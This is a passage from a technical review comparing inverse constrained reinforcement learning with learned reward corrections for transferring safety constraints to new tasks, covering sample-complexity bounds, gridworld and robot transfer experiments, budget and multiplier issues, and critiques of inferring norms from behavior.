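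Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with lava, where one move in four was random. With small penalties the agent kept falling into the lava, and with large ones it took longer to learn. Their method estimates the penalty during training from the range of values the agent currently expects, so the penalty adjusts to each new task.

They also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach goals without hitting obstacles. Over ten runs, the method failed much less often than an unconstrained method and two methods that enforce a cost limit of zero, though it also earned less reward. This is good evidence that a penalty can compete with an explicit constraint when failure ends the task. But the robot received a signal whenever it reached an unsafe state. A learner that has only demonstrations has to guess which states are unsafe, and a very large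 penalty makes wrong guesses matter more. If the learner has mistakenly assigned a penalty of 1 to the bench, multiplying all penalties by a thousand turns a slight reluctance to sit down into a near-prohibition.

### Reward corrections need fewer samples

Yue and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison of the two approaches under a change of task. The approaches are ICRL and inverse reward correction (IRC), their name for learning a term to add to the known reward. IRC is the method of Hugessen and colleagues in a more formal setting. The learner can query any state and action, and it receives both the next state and the action the expert would take in the queried state.

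In a finite problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the number of queries sufficient to estimate the whole set of fitting corrections to within $\epsilon$ is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}\quad\text{for IRC, and}\quad\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2}$$

for the set of fitting costs in ICRL. The factor $\sigma$ grows with the largest possible cost and with $R_{\max}$ divided by the smallest nonzero advantage. Apart from $\sigma$ and constants, the ICRL bound is larger by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 11 for $\gamma=0.7$ and 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. The extra samples go into estimating which untaken actions would have earned more than the expert's, since ICRL puts costs on exactly those actions.

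Yue and colleagues conclude that IRC needs fewer samples than ICRL, and their experiments support this. The bounds alone don't prove it, because both are upper bounds and the one for ICRL may be looser. An error of $\epsilon$ in a reward correction also isn't directly comparable to an error of $\epsilon$ in a cost.

### When a new task outweighs the correction

For strict prohibitions, Yue and colleagues prove that every cost function in ICRL's feasible set still rules out actions that are tempting violations in both the old and the new environment. A violation is tempting if it would earn more reward than the expert's choice. Each of these cost functions gives such an action a positive cost, and with a budget of zero, any positive cost rules it out, however much reward the new task gives for it. The result doesn't cover forbidden actions that weren't tempting in the old environment.

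A reward correction has no such guarantee. The worked example is a grid two cells wide and five long, with the start and the goal at opposite ends of the left column and a forbidden cell between them. The discount factor is 0.7 and the goal has a reward of 10. A correction of -3 on the forbidden cell is enough to explain why the expert goes around it. The new environment raises the goal's reward to 20 and adds 30% randomness in four cells.

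| Environment | Value of going through the forbidden cell | Value of going around |
|---|---|---|
| Old, goal worth 10 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| New, goal worth 20 | 6.8 | 4.0 |

The higher reward alone would have caused the failure, because even without the randomness, going around would be worth 4.8, less than 6.8. But a correction of -6 would have been safe in both environments, and it explains the old behavior just as well. The general theorem likewise only gives conditions under which a particular correction fails. Corrections larger than any future gain do not fail. ICRL's guarantee holds for every cost that fits the expert, whereas IRC's depends on which fitting correction the algorithm returns.

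### Soft constraints under new rewards and dynamics

With a positive budget, ICRL loses its guarantee too. A policy may then incur some cost, so the cost function no longer rules anything out by itself, and the size of each cost matters. Yue and colleagues show that changing the reward still doesn't alter how costly the learner considers a given policy, but changing the dynamics or the expert's policy does.

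They tested the change of reward in a grid where each visit to a forbidden cell counted as 1 against a budget of 0.015. The goal was worth 1 in the old environment. The correction stayed safe when the goal was worth up to 1.4 in the new one, but led to violations at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The learned cost function was safe at every value. The correction was apparently about one and a half times as large as necessary, so it stayed safe when the goal's value rose by up to about that factor.

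They give an example in which ICRL fails when the dynamics change. Ignoring a discount factor common to all the numbers, the budget is 0.8 and entering a certain cell costs 1. The expert never randomizes, so it avoids the cell completely. Any cost above 0.8 would explain this behavior. Suppose the learner chooses 0.85. In the new environment, an attempt to enter the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is 0.9, which is over the budget, but the learner calculates 0.765 and tries to enter. The learned cost has the same weakness here as a learned penalty, because the demonstrations give only a lower bound on its size.

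### When the transferred cost is also nearly optimal

A learner could stay safe by refusing to do anything the expert didn't do, so Yue and colleagues also ask when using a transferred cost loses little reward. Their theorem assumes entropy regularization and the same true constraint in both environments, and it bounds the loss by the larger of two terms. The first depends on the error in the learned cost and on how much the dynamics differ, measured by the largest principal angle between the two environments' shaping terms. It is zero if the dynamics stay the same. The second depends on the loss from using the learned cost with the new reward and multiplier but the old dynamics.

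These conditions are demanding because every policy has to visit every allowed state with at least some minimum frequency. In practice, this means starting some walks in each allowed state or having enough random moves. The constants are also large. If the combined reward is at most 1 and the entropy weight is 1, the second term contains a factor of about 800 for $\gamma=0.7$ and $e^{200}$ for $\gamma=0.99$. The theorem therefore shows what near-optimal transfer depends on, but it doesn't give a useful number. It also uses a finite multiplier, and under entropy regularization no finite multiplier exactly matches the strict prohibitions the theorem is meant for, so it fits soft constraints better.

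### The transfer experiments

In their main experiments, Yue and colleagues used four grids of 49 cells, with forbidden cells between the start and the goal. In the old environments, 5% of moves were random and the goal was worth 1. In the new ones, 10% of moves were random and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15. Each result averages three runs. IRC learned faster in all four old environments. In the new ones, its corrections led to policies that entered forbidden cells. With the costs learned by ICRL, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's.

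The design is clear, but the change of task was severe. Multiplying the only reward by 15 also multiplies the gain from a violation by about 15, and nothing about fitting a correction to the old task would make it large enough to offset that gain.

The other experiment used a simulated half cheetah that must not run too far backward, again with three runs. The new environment multiplied rewards by 1.1 and added noise to what the robot observed. With the correction from the simplest version of Hugessen and colleagues' method, the robot learned safe behavior faster in the old environment but violated the constraint in the new one. The learned cost transferred better. The reward and the observations changed together, so it's hard to say which change caused the violations. The correction may have been too small by a few percent, or the noise may have caused violations that a larger penalty would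 have discouraged.

### Giving the learned cost a new multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2024. They argue that a cost learned by IRL can transfer to a new CMDP without loss, because IRL and ICRL learn the same cost up to a positive factor and training in the new CMDP finds a new multiplier. On the errand where crossing saves 20 steps, the learner keeps 4 as the cost of a crossing and sets the budget to zero. Training raises the multiplier above 5, so the total penalty exceeds 20 and the walker goes around.

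The same step repairs the worked example in the grid with two columns. A cost of 3 on the forbidden cell with a budget of zero rules the cell out, whatever the goal is worth. The step would probably also have repaired most of the failures in the larger grids. If the goal's reward is 15 times as large and nothing else changes, a correction 15 times as large produces exactly the old policy. Yue and colleagues transferred the correction at its original size, so their experiments are evidence against fixed penalties but don't test this proposal.

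For strict prohibitions, then, a transferred cost is safe because the budget is zero, whether a constrained inner loop or ordinary IRL produced the cost function. But the cost must never be negative. A bonus of 4 for taking the path explains the original detour as well as a penalty of 4 on the grass does. Turned into a cost, the bonus assigns -4 to the path and zero to the grass, so a zero budget allows crossing the grass. The cost must also be exactly zero on harmless states, or a zero budget forbids them too. Networks rarely output exact zeros, so in practice someone has to choose a threshold.

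A learner can also violate the constraint while the multiplier is being found. Suppose the multiplier starts at 1 and rises each round by a tenth of the excess cost. A learner with a cost of 4 per crossing then crosses the lawn for about ten rounds before it stops. Removing the forbidden actions from the start avoids this when the prohibition is strict.

Positive budgets are harder to handle, because the new task has no expert whose cost could serve as the budget. The obvious substitute is the expert's cost on the old task. Suppose the walker with $\beta=1$ crosses on one walk in ten when crossing saves 3 steps. IRL learns a penalty of 5.2, so the expert's cost is 0.52. With 0.52 as the budget on the 20-step errand, the multiplier settles at about 4.3 and the learner crosses on one walk in ten, as the rule allows. If the walker had no budget and just disliked crossing by 5.2, the learner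 would be safe but too cautious. The budget must also be applied over the right period. If the gardener allows one crossing per ten days, a learner that applies the budget to each walk and walks three times a day will cross three times as often as it should.

A single multiplier is not enough when the learned function combines several costs. Suppose the errand also passes a flower bed, where a shortcut saves another 3 steps, and each shortcut has its own budget of one walk in ten. IRL learns a penalty of 5.2 on each. On a new errand, crossing the lawn saves 20 steps and the flower bed still saves 3. The expert keeps to both limits, which requires a penalty of 22.2 on the lawn and 5.2 on the flowers. The learner can only scale both penalties by the same amount and limit their combined total:

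| On the new errand | Share of walks across the lawn | Share of walks through the flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with two budgets | 10% | 10% |
| Learner with one multiplier | 20% | practically never |

The learner uses the whole combined budget on the lawn, where it gains the most, and reaches twice the limit there. This can't happen when the budgets are zero, because non-negative costs add up to zero only if each one is zero.

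A new multiplier also scales up any errors the learned cost has picked up from the assumed reward. Suppose the walker avoids the lawn only because they like the trees along the path, which are worth 4 steps to them. A learner that leaves out the trees and sets the budget to zero won't cross on the 20-step errand, although the walker would. A fixed penalty of 4 would have given the right answer.

When budgets are positive, such mistakes can also make the learner unsafe. Suppose the walker with the budget of one crossing in ten also stops at the bench on half of all walks, and the learner overestimates their enjoyment of it by 2. The learned function then includes a cost of 2 per stop, which raises the expert's total cost from 0.52 to 1.52. On a new errand that doesn't pass the bench, the learner can use the whole 1.52 for crossing the lawn, so it crosses on 29% of walks. Hugessen and colleagues'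 extra term, which pushes costs on the expert's data toward zero, would reduce the false cost of the bench. But because this expert sometimes crosses the lawn, the term would also reduce the cost of the grass, so it is better suited to strict prohibitions.

### Whether an inferred reward can represent a norm

Some critics reject inferred rewards for reasons other than the size of a penalty. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, responded to a proposal to teach machines ethical behavior through IRL. They argue that a system should not only reproduce good behavior but also be able to state its intentions and reasons, name the norm it is following, and explain what it would have done in other circumstances. A reward inferred from behavior provides none of this, and people can't easily correct it by telling the system what it got wrong.

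Arnold and colleagues give the example of a shopper who can buy a trinket for 30 or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 to the shopper, and getting caught costs 100. If the chance of getting caught is below 30%, stealing gains more on average, and a system that learns from the shopper learns to steal. They use the example to warn about bad demonstrations, but a small change shows how good demonstrations can also mislead. If the chance is 40%, stealing gains 20 on average and buying gains 30, so the shopper pays, as an honest shopper would. If the price then rises to 45, buying gains 15, and the shopper who merely fears punishment starts to steal. A learner that explained the earlier payments with a fixed penalty of 40 for stealing also starts to steal.

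The technical argument concerns norms that depend on the past. In an environment with three states, an agent must alternate between two actions each time it returns to a certain state. Every reward defined on states and actions has an optimal policy that always takes the same action there, so that policy is wrong half the time, and choosing at random doesn't help.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tests a more realistic case. A robot should care for a patient only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent, but the robot's state doesn't record old signals. In each of 500 trials, IRL learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In every trial, the resulting policy did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps, about as often as if it had chosen by tossing a coin.

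Adding the patient's last signal to the state would solve the problem, because a reward could then favor the right action. But Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers would have to know which parts of the past matter, which is nearly the same as already knowing the norm. Recording the entire past would avoid this, but the agent would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalize. They prefer to infer a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, because such a formula determines what the agent needs to remember.

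Their answer is reasonable for a robot that has to learn many unfamiliar norms. For a single known kind of rule, such as consent, adding a memory of one signal is easy. They concede that their method would take a long time to find the consent norm, and they don't report testing it on that problem. When they applied it to 50 simulated agents that followed random rewards on a small grid, following the inferred norms often earned nearly as much reward as the agents got.

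The argument about memory applies to learned constraints as much as to learned rewards. A cost function that depends only on the current state and action also can't distinguish a patient who has consented from one who hasn't, so ICRL would fail in the same way. A richer state would help ICRL and IRL equally.

The critics' proposal resembles a strict constraint in that a larger reward cannot justify a violation. Arnold and colleagues want an agent to satisfy its norms as far as possible and to maximize reward only among the actions that do. In their example, a norm forbids the nearer of two goals in a grid, and the agent goes to the other one even if the forbidden goal has the higher reward. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) also supports hybrids of stated principles and learning, but it includes rewards based on moral frameworks as well as safety constraints. On that view, a reward can encode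 a norm if someone states the norm first.

A strict rule can also be too rigid. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, later noted that neither logic-based nor data-based proposals had dealt with the spirit of a norm, which a rigid reading often misses. If someone collapses in the middle of the lawn, the walker should run across the grass despite the sign. A learner with a moderate penalty and a large reward for helping would cross, but one with a budget of zero would go around.
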